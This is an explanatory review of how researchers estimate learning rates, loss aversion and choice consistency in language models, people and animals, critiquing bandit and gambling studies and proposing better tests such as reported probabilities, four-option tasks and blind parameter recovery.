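The actual language models weren't quite so extreme. They almost always chose Planet X first, but when the planets were equally good, they chose Planet Y about half the time overall in many conditions. Early outcomes must have influenced their later choices in many runs. When the planets differed, Planet X was always the better one, so a bias towards X would have looked like fast learning.

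The study's results section attributes the high β to "genuine over-determinism", but its closing section leaves open whether the learning model is misspecified and proposes adding perseveration to it. The second position is safer because the fit doesn't distinguish a slow learner from an agent that ignores outcomes, so it can't establish either.

### Deterministic decoding

At each step of its answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

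Schubert and colleagues used this setting. Almost all the variation between their 50 runs came from randomising the payouts, the machines' letters and the order of the letters, and very little came from randomness in Claude's choices. The softmax rule, however, assumes that each choice is partly random. When the learning model is fitted to a deterministic agent, β measures how much of the agent's rule the model fails to capture. If Claude preferred certain letters, for instance, the fit would count that preference as noise.

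If the log-odds of two answers are β times their difference in value, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 should halve β, because it halves the log-odds. In the planet task, the fitted β of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 stayed close to 5 at both temperatures, as it would if their β at temperature 1 were 10 or more and the limit of 5 hid the change. Gemini 2.5's β fell to about 0.9 at temperature 2 when one planet was better, and about 2% of its answers at that temperature named neither planet.

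The study tested four decoding settings to check that the results did not depend on them, but two of the four are nearly equivalent. Both used a top-p of 0.5, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up half of the total probability. When there are two valid answers, the more probable one usually accounts for at least half by itself, so it is the only token left to pick, whether the temperature is 0 or 1.

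### Loss aversion in a card game

Li and colleagues estimated λ itself, using the Iowa Gambling Task. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, apparently with 120 runs of 80 draws each, and compared them with 120 people. The table gives their median estimates of λ and of the curvature ρ. The last column, λ·10^ρ, is the weight the agent gives a loss relative to a gain one-tenth its size.

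| | λ | Curvature ρ | Weight of a tenfold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.95 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.17 | 0.94 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.21 | 0.94 | 10.7 |
| o4-mini | 1.49 | 0.82 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.87 | 0.84 | 13.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that four of the five language models were more averse to losses than people, with GPT-4o as the exception. But λ measures the weight of a loss relative to a gain of the same size, and the penalties in this task are rare and large. For a tenfold loss, most of the difference between people and language models comes from the curvature. GPT-4o's λ is close to the human median, but according to the fit, it weighs such a loss five times as heavily as the median person does.

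Li and colleagues report, as evidence that their estimates are sound, that independent runs of the fitting software converged on the same values. This doesn't show that the fit would recover a known λ from 80 draws. Another reason for caution is that the standard deviation of λ is only 0.0015 across runs of DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1.15 across people. The runs may really have been that similar, but a hierarchical fit pulls estimates towards the group average, which could produce the same result.

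The model's decay rule can also turn repetition into an apparent reliance on past outcomes. A deck that pays a utility of u on every draw gains value each time the agent chooses it, up to a limit of

u / (1 − A)

The limit is about 45 times a single payoff with DeepSeek-R1's A of 0.978, and 3.4 times with the human median of 0.70. All five language models had a higher A than people did. An agent that returned to a deck out of habit would tend to get a high A, and its returns after penalties could lower its estimated λ.

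In one robustness check, Li and colleagues added 100 or 200 points to every outcome, which brought some losses closer to zero or above it, and repeated the task ten times with GPT-4o. The model still favoured the good deck with rarer penalties over the good deck with frequent small ones. Its preference therefore seems to depend more on how often a bad outcome occurs than on whether that outcome is below zero. The researchers did not run this check on o4-mini or DeepSeek-R1, the two models with the highest λ.

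Li and colleagues also estimated "reward sensitivity" and "punishment sensitivity" in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, where players work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. In the fitted model, the player divides its attention among the three rules. After each piece of feedback, attention moves part of the way towards the rules consistent with it, by a fraction r if the feedback was "correct" and p if it was "incorrect". Both r and p are learning rates and don't measure the weight of a reward or a loss. Players also lose no points for an error in this task.

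All the median estimates were above 0.95, so one round of feedback redirected almost all attention. People had a slightly higher rate after "correct" (0.998) than after "incorrect" (0.955), while DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly higher rate after "incorrect" (0.9999) than after "correct" (0.973). GPT-4o's average r was only 0.002 higher than people's, a gap too small to see in their choices, but it equals almost 19 standard deviations because the estimates within each group are nearly identical.

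In a third task, people and GPT-4o differed greatly on a fitted parameter, but this difference also has almost no effect on behaviour. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players bet between 5% and 95% of their points on the colour of the box that hides a coin. In the fitted model, the value of losing a bet is log(1 + R·x), where x is the number of points left and R is a "risk aversion" parameter. The median R was 6.4 for people and 513 for GPT-4o. When R·x is large, this value is close to log R + log x, and log R is the same for every bet. Starting from 100 points, going from the smallest bet to the largest lowers the value of losing by 2.92 when R is 6.4 and by 2.94 when it is 513, so the two estimates predict nearly the same bets.

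### Ratings against choices

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, avoided the difficulties of learning by stating every payoff and probability in the prompt. In June 2026 they gave nine language models two tasks involving sums from £0.20 to £12. The models rated how winning or losing a sum would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50, and chose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble. Each model did 30 runs of 90 choices, and a third of the choices set a possible gain against a possible loss.

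The table compares the two. The first column is the fitted rating of a £1 loss divided by that of a £1 gain, ignoring sign. The second is λ, estimated from the gambles that mix gains and losses. That fit allows separate curvatures for gains and losses, so the relative weight of losses changes with the size of the stakes. The last column gives the weight the same estimates imply at £10.

| | Ratings, £1 | Choices, £1 (λ) | Choices, £10 |
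|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.36 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.86 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 1.59 | 1.16 |

In the ratings, gains counted for more than losses in eight of the nine language models. In the choices, the two had nearly equal weight, whereas estimates for people usually give losses around twice the weight of gains (λ around 2). The two λ values furthest from 1, those for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini, are the least trustworthy. None of the money-based models of choice fitted Llama 4 Maverick well, and GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when it was worse on average.

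An observer who relied on the ratings would have predicted the wrong choices. The ratings also depended on how Marks and Vollberg asked for them. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the sums in a single prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the money. GPT-5 nano no longer rated gains more strongly than losses, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. A choice always involves a comparison too, so Marks and Vollberg caution against concluding that language models have one set of values for feelings and another for decisions.

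Marks and Vollberg suggest that the asymmetry in isolated ratings could come from training text, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also rated gains more strongly than losses, even though it had not been trained to be agreeable. They treat this result as preliminary because the data came from an earlier version of the prompts.

The near-neutral choices may come from calculating each option's average payoff. Five of the language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was better on average and at most 10% of the time when it was worse. An agent that multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the option with the larger total will do this, and its λ will be close to 1. Such an agent might weigh losses differently in a task where it can't do this calculation.

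### How consistency gets into λ

Marks and Vollberg also estimated λ for GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 from all the choices together, and they point out that this version of λ partly reflects how consistent the choices are. λ has no effect when every option is a gain. When every option is a loss, it multiplies the values of both options, so raising λ has the same effect as raising β. The fit uses a single β for all choices, so if an agent follows value more strictly when choosing between losses than between gains, the fit can only represent this by raising λ.

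Suppose an agent values money in proportion to its amount. Offered a sure £4 or a 50% chance of £10, it takes the gamble 73% of the time. The gamble is worth £1 more on average, which implies a β of 1. Offered a sure loss of £4 or a 50% chance of losing £10, it takes the sure loss 82% of the time. The sure loss is better by £1 on average, so β·λ must be 1.5. Together these choices give a λ of 1.5, although the agent has never weighed a gain against a loss and might give the two equal weight when it does.

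Estimates from mixed gambles alone avoid this problem. When each choice had its own prompt, the two estimates of λ for Kimi K2.5 were close, at 1.05 from mixed gambles and 1.07 from all choices. When the model made all its choices in one prompt, λ from all choices was 1.28, and it is hard to know how much of that is loss aversion.

Nearly deterministic choices cause a different problem. In a second study, Marks and Vollberg had the same two language models choose whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise or fall by stated percentages. The choices were identical in three of the six conditions. The language models bought whenever the gain was larger than the loss and declined when the two were equal, and the fit gave a λ of 1.106 with a confidence interval from about 1.10 to 1.12.

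That interval is far too narrow. It measures how much the estimate varies when the software resamples the runs, and the runs all follow the same rule. An even-handed agent that declines whenever it is indifferent would make the same choices. So would an agent with any λ between 1 and 1.11, if it values money in proportion to its amount, because 10 against 9 is among the closest unequal pairs of payoffs the study could offer. Marks and Vollberg mark a λ as unidentifiable when the fitted model predicts at least 98% of choices. This rule excluded five of the six conditions, and λ was 1.007 in the remaining one.

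### Wording, order and the visible history

In a bandit task, a language model also reacts to words that don't affect the payoffs. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, asked Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to choose repeatedly among three options and varied the options' names. Some names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". Others were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which either matched the payoffs or had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped.

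The study measured regret, which is 0 for an agent that always picks the best option and 1 for one that always picks the worst. The table gives the results for a version of the task about choosing fields to farm, with ten runs per condition.

| | Random names | Matching names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

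In these runs each option always gave the same reward, so trying each one once would have revealed the best. Qwen3 and OLMo mostly stayed with the option called "Highest" although it gave the smallest reward. The names acted as strong starting expectations. An observer who fitted learning rates with equal starting values would have to attribute this persistence to something else, most likely a very low α−. The names barely affected Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the problem varies a good deal between language models.

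Austin and colleagues also compared average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 with payoffs of −25, −50 and −75. The language models explored much more when the payoffs were negative. A learner that weighs gains and losses equally and starts from 0 does the same, as it did with the win and loss pairs in the value learning task, so the extra exploration doesn't by itself show a strong reaction to losses. Austin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that language models judge a reward against a scale they have come to expect from their training text.

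Unequal learning rates could not have caused the difference in their experiment. The prompt summarised the history as the average reward from each option and left out the order of the outcomes, so the agent couldn't give an outcome more weight based on what it expected at the time.

Even a prompt that lists every earlier outcome differs from the situation the learning model describes. A person has to carry a running impression from one trial to the next, and the update rule is a theory of how that impression changes. A language model can reread the whole list at each choice. It could count wins, copy its last answer or look only at the latest few lines, and none of these requires a prediction error.

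The list also includes the language model's own past choices, and a long run of identical answers may make the model more likely to repeat that answer. Marks and Vollberg left past choices out of the history in their stock-trading study because of this risk. Schubert and colleagues included them, as did the planet study.

The order in which a prompt lists the options can matter as much as their names. In the planet task, the prompt always mentioned X before Y, which may be why nearly every run began with X. Schubert and colleagues assigned random letters to the machines and shuffled their order. On average, this keeps a preference for a position or a letter from favouring one machine, but within a run, a preference for a letter could still look like a tendency to repeat choices.

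The studies also differ in how much the language models could reason before answering. The planet study cut each answer off after a single token, and its models hardly ever reconsidered. Li and colleagues asked for written reasons before every choice, and their models learned the good decks faster than people. The tasks and language models differ too, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the reasoning.

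What counts as a gain for a language model may also depend on the alternatives. In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Hayes, Yax and Palminteri found that language models in bandit tasks tend to value an outcome relative to the others available at the time, and that a learning model with these relative values describes their choices well. Such an agent would treat a payoff of 0 as a gain when the alternative is −1 and as a loss when it is +1. If a researcher estimated λ by treating 0 as always neutral, the result would depend on which payoffs were offered together.

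Marks and Vollberg estimated λ for language models that include several released within the past year, but they used described gambles, which involve no learning. In these studies, Claude v1.3 is the only language model with separate positive and negative learning rates fitted to its choices in bandit tasks. It is unclear whether anyone has fitted such rates to a recent language model using a learning model that includes habit.

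## What would narrow the answer: better tasks, more trials or access to internals?

A better task or a few exact choice probabilities could reveal unequal learning rates where thousands of ordinary trials might not. The loss-aversion weight λ is harder to infer because an observer also needs an outcome that the agent counts as neither a gain nor a loss, even if the observer can read the agent's internal signals.

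### A task with four options

In most bandit tasks, a confirmation bias and a habit both make an agent repeat its choices. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task in which a habit alone should create no preference. It has four options with normally distributed rewards. Two options average 2 points and two average 1. In each pair, one option's rewards vary less (standard deviation 0.5) than the other's (standard deviation 1).

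The agent first makes 50 choices between the variable 2-point option and the steady 1-point option, and 50 between the steady 2-point option and the variable 1-point option. It sees the outcomes of both options every time. It then makes 50 choices between the two 2-point options and 50 between the two 1-point options, without seeing any outcomes, so it can't learn more.

During learning, the agent mostly picks the 2-point options and passes over the 1-point options. If it has a confirmation bias, it gives extra weight to better-than-expected results from options it picks and worse-than-expected results from options it passes over. These surprises are larger for variable options, so the agent overrates the variable 2-point option more than the other 2-point option, and underrates the variable 1-point option more than the other 1-point option.

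An agent with equal learning rates should have no preference in either pair, even if it has a habit. Each learning pair has a steady option and a variable one, with averages 1 point apart, so the pairs are about equally hard for the agent and it picks the two 2-point options about equally often.

| Agent | Prefers among the 2-point options | Prefers among the 1-point options |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Variable | Steady |
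| The opposite bias | Steady | Variable |
| Equal learning rates, with or without a habit | Neither | Neither |
| Likes risk | Variable | Variable |
| Learns more from all good news | Variable | Variable |
| Counts losses double | Almost no preference | Steady |

Vidal-Perez and colleagues discuss the first four cases, and the other two follow from the payoffs. An agent that learns more from good news about any option, chosen or not, overrates both variable options, so in this task it looks the same as an agent that likes risk.

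Loss aversion matters because the variable 1-point option pays less than 0 about 16% of the time. An agent with a λ of 2 and equal learning rates values it at 0.92, compared with almost exactly 1 for the steady option. This produces half of the pattern that indicates a confirmation bias. Adding 3 points to every payoff would solve this problem by eliminating almost all losses. An agent whose utility curve bends upwards at high payoffs and downwards at low ones could still produce the whole pattern, though there is no particular reason to expect one.

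The preference may also be small. With αCON = 0.31 and αDIS = 0.19, an agent that always picks the better option during learning values the variable 2-point option at about 2.20 and the steady one at 2.10. With a β of 5, it picks the variable option 62% of the time.

Chance can easily hide a gap of 0.10. At a learning rate of 0.25, the last few payoffs of the learning phase strongly influence the final values, and the gap between two equally good options typically ends up about 0.42 away from its average. Extra choices without feedback would only measure this accidental gap more precisely. An observer would need to repeat the whole task about 40 times, and combine both pairs, before the average preference was twice its standard error. This is easy with an AI agent that can start afresh each time, but with people it means testing a group, and the result describes the group rather than any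 one person.

The paper contains only simulations of the task, with 10,000 datasets for each level of bias or habit. It is unclear whether anyone has since run the task with people or AI agents.

### What a reported probability adds

An observer can often copy an AI agent, return it to its starting state and run it for thousands of trials. With some agents, the observer can also see the probability of each option before the agent chooses, which is far more informative than the choice itself.

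Suppose the agent chooses A with a probability of 73.1%. The log-odds are then 1, so β times the difference in value, plus any habit, equals 1. A single choice of A would be unsurprising whether that probability were 55% or 95%. To estimate the log-odds to within 0.1 from choices alone, an observer would need about 2,000 copies of the agent in the same state.

Reported probabilities are especially useful for agents whose choices hardly ever vary. With machines worth 0.8 and 0.2, 100 choices could hardly separate a β of 10 from a β of 20. But the log-odds of choosing the better machine are 6 for the first learner and 12 for the second, so a single reported probability is enough to distinguish them.

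Exact probabilities can also reveal the learning rates without a fit. Write x(WL) for the log-odds of choosing an option again after playing it twice, with a win and then a loss, and use the same notation for other sequences. If the agent follows the two-rate model with a softmax rule, then

1 − α+ = [x(WW) − x(LW)] / [x(W) − x(L)]

1 − α− = [x(WL) − x(LL)] / [x(W) − x(L)]

Each numerator measures how much the first outcome still matters after a second play, and the denominator measures how much it mattered before that play. For the agent with learning rates of 0.4 and 0.1, a β of 5 and a starting value of 0, the denominator is 2. The first numerator is 1.2, which gives an α+ of 0.4, and the second is 1.8, which gives an α− of 0.1.

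β, the starting value and the reward weights all cancel, so the observer doesn't need to know them. A habit cancels too, because each subtraction compares two histories with the same choices but different outcomes. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data, because the agent's earlier choices and outcomes differ from trial to trial.

A third play provides a check, because the same calculation should give the same two rates again if they are fixed. For a learner that uses the ideal estimate (w + 1) / (n + 2), both rates are 0.25 after two plays and 0.20 after three. The observer would correctly conclude that this learner treats wins and losses equally and that its learning rate falls with experience. This test would be a good way to find out whether the small networks of Schubert and colleagues really learn unequally from gains and losses.

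Even exact choice probabilities can't distinguish agents that choose with the same probabilities. If the only payoffs are +1 and −1, agents A and B remain indistinguishable, and the observer still can't separate λ from an unknown starting value. The observer needs to add another outcome. If the agent knows that three options pay −1, 0 and +1, the observer can divide the log-odds of choosing 0 over −1 by the log-odds of choosing +1 over 0. An agent with a β of 1.5 and a λ of 2 makes these choices with probabilities of 95% and 82%, or log-odds of 3 and 1.5, which give a ratio of 2. The ratio equals λ only if the agent treats 0 as neutral and doesn't value each further point less than the last. Exact probabilities also can't show whether the extra weight on losses is a preference or a mistake.

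Many short runs are also more useful than one long run. Once a learner has settled on an option, its choices reveal little about how it learns, and each reset provides new early trials.

Long runs cause a further problem for language models that learn in context, because the prompt must contain the earlier outcomes. By trial 5,000, it may list 4,999 of them. The model may use the beginning, middle and end of such a list differently, or keep repeating an answer it has already given many times, so one pair of learning rates might not describe both its fifth choice and its 5,000th. Replacing the list with averages would shorten the prompt but remove the order of the outcomes, which is needed to estimate the learning rates.

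Six short prompts would be enough for the calculation above, and the observer can write the histories directly into them. As long as the format is the same, it makes no difference whether the model made the listed choices, because the text is its only input. The random names of the options and their order should vary between repetitions, since a preference for a name could otherwise distort all six probabilities.

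Answer probabilities are less useful for models that reason before answering. Once a model has written "so I should choose A", the probability of A is close to 100%, whatever it was before the reasoning began. The observer therefore has to sample many separate pieces of reasoning and count the answers, which brings back most of the work of using choices alone.

### When a flexible model stands in for the agent

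Researchers who can't query an agent directly sometimes train a neural network to predict its choices and then experiment on the network. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) used simulated agents to test the assumption that a network that predicts an agent's choices well also responds to rewards as the agent does.

The agents made 200 choices among four options with drifting payoffs. Their choices depended on learned values, on a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice, or on a mixture of the two in known proportions. Xie trained several networks to predict these choices, including a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. He then replaced the rewards in each agent's history with another agent's rewards, kept the choices the same, and measured how much the predictions changed. Since Xie knew the agents' equations, he could calculate how much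 the predictions should have changed.

For agents that relied only on learned values, the fine-tuned Llama gave the actual choices a typical probability of 68%, close to the 70% from the true equations. When both were given the wrong rewards, Llama's figure fell to 56% and the equations' figure fell to 9%. Someone who experimented only on Llama would have wrongly concluded that rewards had little influence on these agents, whose choices depended entirely on them.

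Llama could predict well without relying much on rewards because past choices carry information about those rewards. An agent that has stayed with an option for ten trials has probably been getting good rewards from it. A version of Llama that Xie trained without rewards reached 62% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

A simple learning model with one learning rate predicted less accurately than Llama, at 57%, but responded more accurately to the replaced rewards. Its error was 0.41 and Llama's was 0.54, where 0 is a perfect response. In a second task, where agents searched a grid of 25 squares, Llama predicted better and responded more accurately. Predictive accuracy therefore does not indicate whether a model responds faithfully. The comparison is limited because Xie fine-tuned Llama only once per condition and the simple model shares its update rule with the agents in the first task.

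A network trained on an agent's choices could understate the effect of gains and losses in the same way. Anyone with access to the agent itself can avoid this by changing the rewards in the agent's own history.

Other researchers use a network only for the part of the model they are unsure about. In *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025) studied mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a pattern was on. They kept a simple choice rule, in which each choice depends on the pattern and on a bias towards one side, and used a network to learn how the strength of these two influences changes after each trial.

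In simulations where only correct choices led to learning, the network recovered this asymmetry, and its accuracy improved with more data. When Liu and colleagues applied the method to real mice, it predicted the choices of held-out mice better than standard learning rules did. The inferred updates differed after correct and incorrect choices and were larger after a run of rewards. Updates after an error tended to make the mouse less accurate.

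A habit would produce an update that strengthens a response even when it was wrong. Liu and colleagues mention perseveration, forgetting and a mismatch between the model and the mice as possible explanations. They also describe the problem as under-constrained. When they repeated the fit from different random starting points, the networks predicted about equally well but learned somewhat different update rules, although the main features were the same each time. Even a perfectly recovered rule of this kind would not separate how large a reward the mouse registers from how fast it learns, because the rule describes only how each outcome changes behaviour.

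The automated search in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* also tries to remove parameters that hardly vary between people, so it could remove a real asymmetry that everyone has to the same degree. Neither this check nor the one for correlated parameters would show that λ depends on an assumed starting value, because a value fixed in advance can't vary or correlate with anything.

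### Asymmetric signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked directly for asymmetric prediction errors. The idea came from distributional reinforcement learning, in which algorithms keep many value estimates for the same situation instead of a single average. In one version, each estimate has its own α+ and α−, so it settles at a different expectile. For a 50:50 chance of 1 or 0, an α+ of 0.4 and an α− of 0.1 give an estimate of 0.8, and swapping the two rates gives 0.2. Together, the estimates describe the whole range of possible rewards.

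*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to dopamine neurons, which fire faster than usual when a reward is better than expected and slower when it is worse. The paper used recordings from mice that smelled an odour and then received a reward of unpredictable size.

The review by Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, explains how the recordings reveal an asymmetry. For each neuron, the researchers found the reversal point, the reward size that leaves its firing rate at the usual level. They then measured how steeply the neuron's response rose for larger rewards and fell for smaller ones. If the slopes act as learning rates, the neuron's degree of optimism is

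α+ / (α+ + α−)

A neuron that responds more steeply to good surprises should be connected to an optimistic value estimate. Only a larger reward would exceed that estimate, so the neuron should have a higher reversal point. Dabney and colleagues found this relation. The neurons also differed widely in their asymmetry, and their reversal points were consistent between two halves of the data.

The match between slopes and reversal points is the most convincing part of the evidence, because simpler explanations don't account for it. For example, noise combined with a limit on firing rates can make neurons with the same reversal point appear to have different ones. But in simulations by Dabney and colleagues, these effects produced a negative relation between reversal point and asymmetry, while the real neurons showed a positive one.

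Similar differences exist outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in a region at the front of the brain had different reversal points. A neuron's reversal point with one set of pictures predicted its reversal point with another (a correlation of 0.41), so the neurons were not just responding to particular pictures.

An asymmetry in single neurons doesn't establish an asymmetry in the whole animal. Optimistic and pessimistic neurons can balance out, and the artificial agents that Dabney and colleagues simulated chose by averaging their estimates. Conversely, neurons could respond evenly to good and bad surprises while the connections they act on change more after one than the other. Dabney and colleagues think both mechanisms could operate together, but that the second can't be the only one, given the asymmetry they found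 in firing.

The source of the asymmetry in firing is also uncertain. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* proposes that it arises from the way neurons encode rewards. If so, the slopes reflect an uneven reward signal instead of separate learning rates, and the recordings have the same ambiguity as choices.

Lesions provide some evidence that the signal affects behaviour. In a 2020 review, Lowet and colleagues describe experiments in which damage to the lateral habenula, a small region deep in the brain, mainly reduced dopamine neurons' responses to bad surprises. The animals also became more optimistic in seeking rewards. At the time of the review, nobody had tested whether making dopamine neurons more optimistic leads animals to take more risks.

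### Prediction errors inside a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues searched for prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B. In their first task, Llama chose left or right twice in a row, and the combination determined how many points it received. There were 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each run. A learning model described Llama's choices much better than a model that only counted how often Llama had made each choice before.

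The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, in the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the learning model's prediction errors, so the errors account for about a third of the variation in the feature's activity.

A feature can follow prediction errors without influencing choices, so Demircan and colleagues tested this by setting the feature to 0 before each choice. Llama then earned fewer points, and its choices fitted the learning model less well. Doing the same to the feature in that layer least related to prediction errors did not worsen the fit. Multiplying the first feature by −10 also weakened the signals for values and errors in later layers.

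In a second task, Llama had to predict the moves of a simple learning agent on a grid. Switching off four features that tracked the agent's prediction errors made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while switching off control features in the same layers had very little effect.

These interventions show that Llama's behaviour depends on the features, which a correlation alone couldn't show. The controls are weaker than they look, because the feature least related to prediction errors might also be rarely active, in which case switching it off would do little whatever it represented. A better control would be a feature that is as active as the ones being tested but unrelated to reward.

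Demircan and colleagues compared the features with a learning model that has a single learning rate, so they didn't test whether Llama responds unequally to good and bad surprises. That test would need a zero point. Neurons have a natural one, which is their usual firing rate when nothing unexpected happens. The features of these autoencoders are never negative, so either a feature represents a bad surprise by being less active, or a different feature represents it.

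Suppose a feature has an activity of 1 after a loss, 2 after a payoff of 0 and 4 after a gain, and the agent expected 0 each time. If 2 is the zero point, the gain has twice the effect of the loss. If an observer instead uses the midpoint of the range, 2.5, the two effects are equal. The observer could settle which zero point is right by finding the activity level at which the feature leaves the next choice unchanged.

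The size of a signal also doesn't show how much it affects the rest of the network. Later layers could amplify or shrink bad surprises. To test this, the observer could raise and lower the feature by the same amount from its zero point and compare how much each change shifts the log-odds of the next choice. If raising it adds 1.0 and lowering it subtracts 0.4, good surprises affect behaviour more than bad ones of equal signal strength.

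Even perfect knowledge of the prediction errors would not determine λ. Two of the agents described earlier have λ values of 2 and 1, but their prediction errors are identical on every play because their outcomes and starting values all differ by 0.5.

To tell these agents apart, an observer would have to read their registered rewards or values and know which level of activity represents zero. The most direct way to find that level is to give the agent a payoff it treats as neutral, but with such a payoff the observer can also infer λ from choices. Internal signals are more useful for checking where an asymmetry arises. If the error after a loss is already twice as large as it should be, the reward signal is uneven. If the error is the right size but changes the value twice as much as an equally large good surprise does, the learning rates are unequal.

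### A blind test on agents with known weights

A stricter test than parameter recovery would have one team build the agents and another team infer the weights without knowing them.

Xie's study comes close in some respects. Neither the networks nor the fitted learning models had access to the agents' true weights, and Xie chose the main tests before looking at the final data. But the hidden weight set how much learned value influenced the agents relative to their last choice, not how much losses counted relative to gains.

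Xie's results also show why such a test should include agents that make decisions in different ways. In one check, he fitted equations of the correct form to each agent's first 150 choices. For at least 85% of the agents in every condition, several combinations of parameters fitted exactly equally well. When the true weight on learned value was 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights that fitted nearly as well as the best one spanned a range of 0.44 on average. When the true weight was 0.5 or higher, the range was less than 0.09.

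These agents always favour the highest-scoring option by the same margin, however small its lead. When only learned value matters, the top option has a probability of 92.5% and each of the others has 2.5%. Reported probabilities would therefore show only which option is ahead, and the calculation with six log-odds, which works for a softmax agent, would fail.

A blind test for gain and loss weights could work as follows:

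1. One team builds a set of agents. Some have unequal learning rates and some have unequal reward weights. Others treat gains and losses evenly but have strong habits, pessimistic starting values, curved utility or a separate memory for recent outcomes.
2. The set includes pairs like A and B, which no analysis of the available choices can separate. For these, the correct answer is that the data don't determine λ.
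3. The other team first sees only choices, then receives the choice probabilities, and finally gets access to the agents' internals. At each stage it submits estimates with ranges of uncertainty, which it can't change later.
4. The observers also predict how each agent will behave in a new task, for example one in which it can walk away with 0.

Such a test needs many agents that weigh gains and losses equally, because the main risk is finding an asymmetry that isn't there. A method that wrongly flagged 5% of these agents would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 59, so a clean result on ten would be weak evidence.

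The builders have to be careful about which value of λ they treat as the true one. In a scripted agent, λ is a number in the code. In a trained network, they know only the weights in the training reward, which the network may not have learned. One solution is to train a language model to imitate a scripted agent with a known λ, then check that it makes the same choices as the agent on gambles left out of its training data. The builders would then know which λ describes the model's behaviour, though the model might produce that behaviour without any internal quantity that corresponds to λ.
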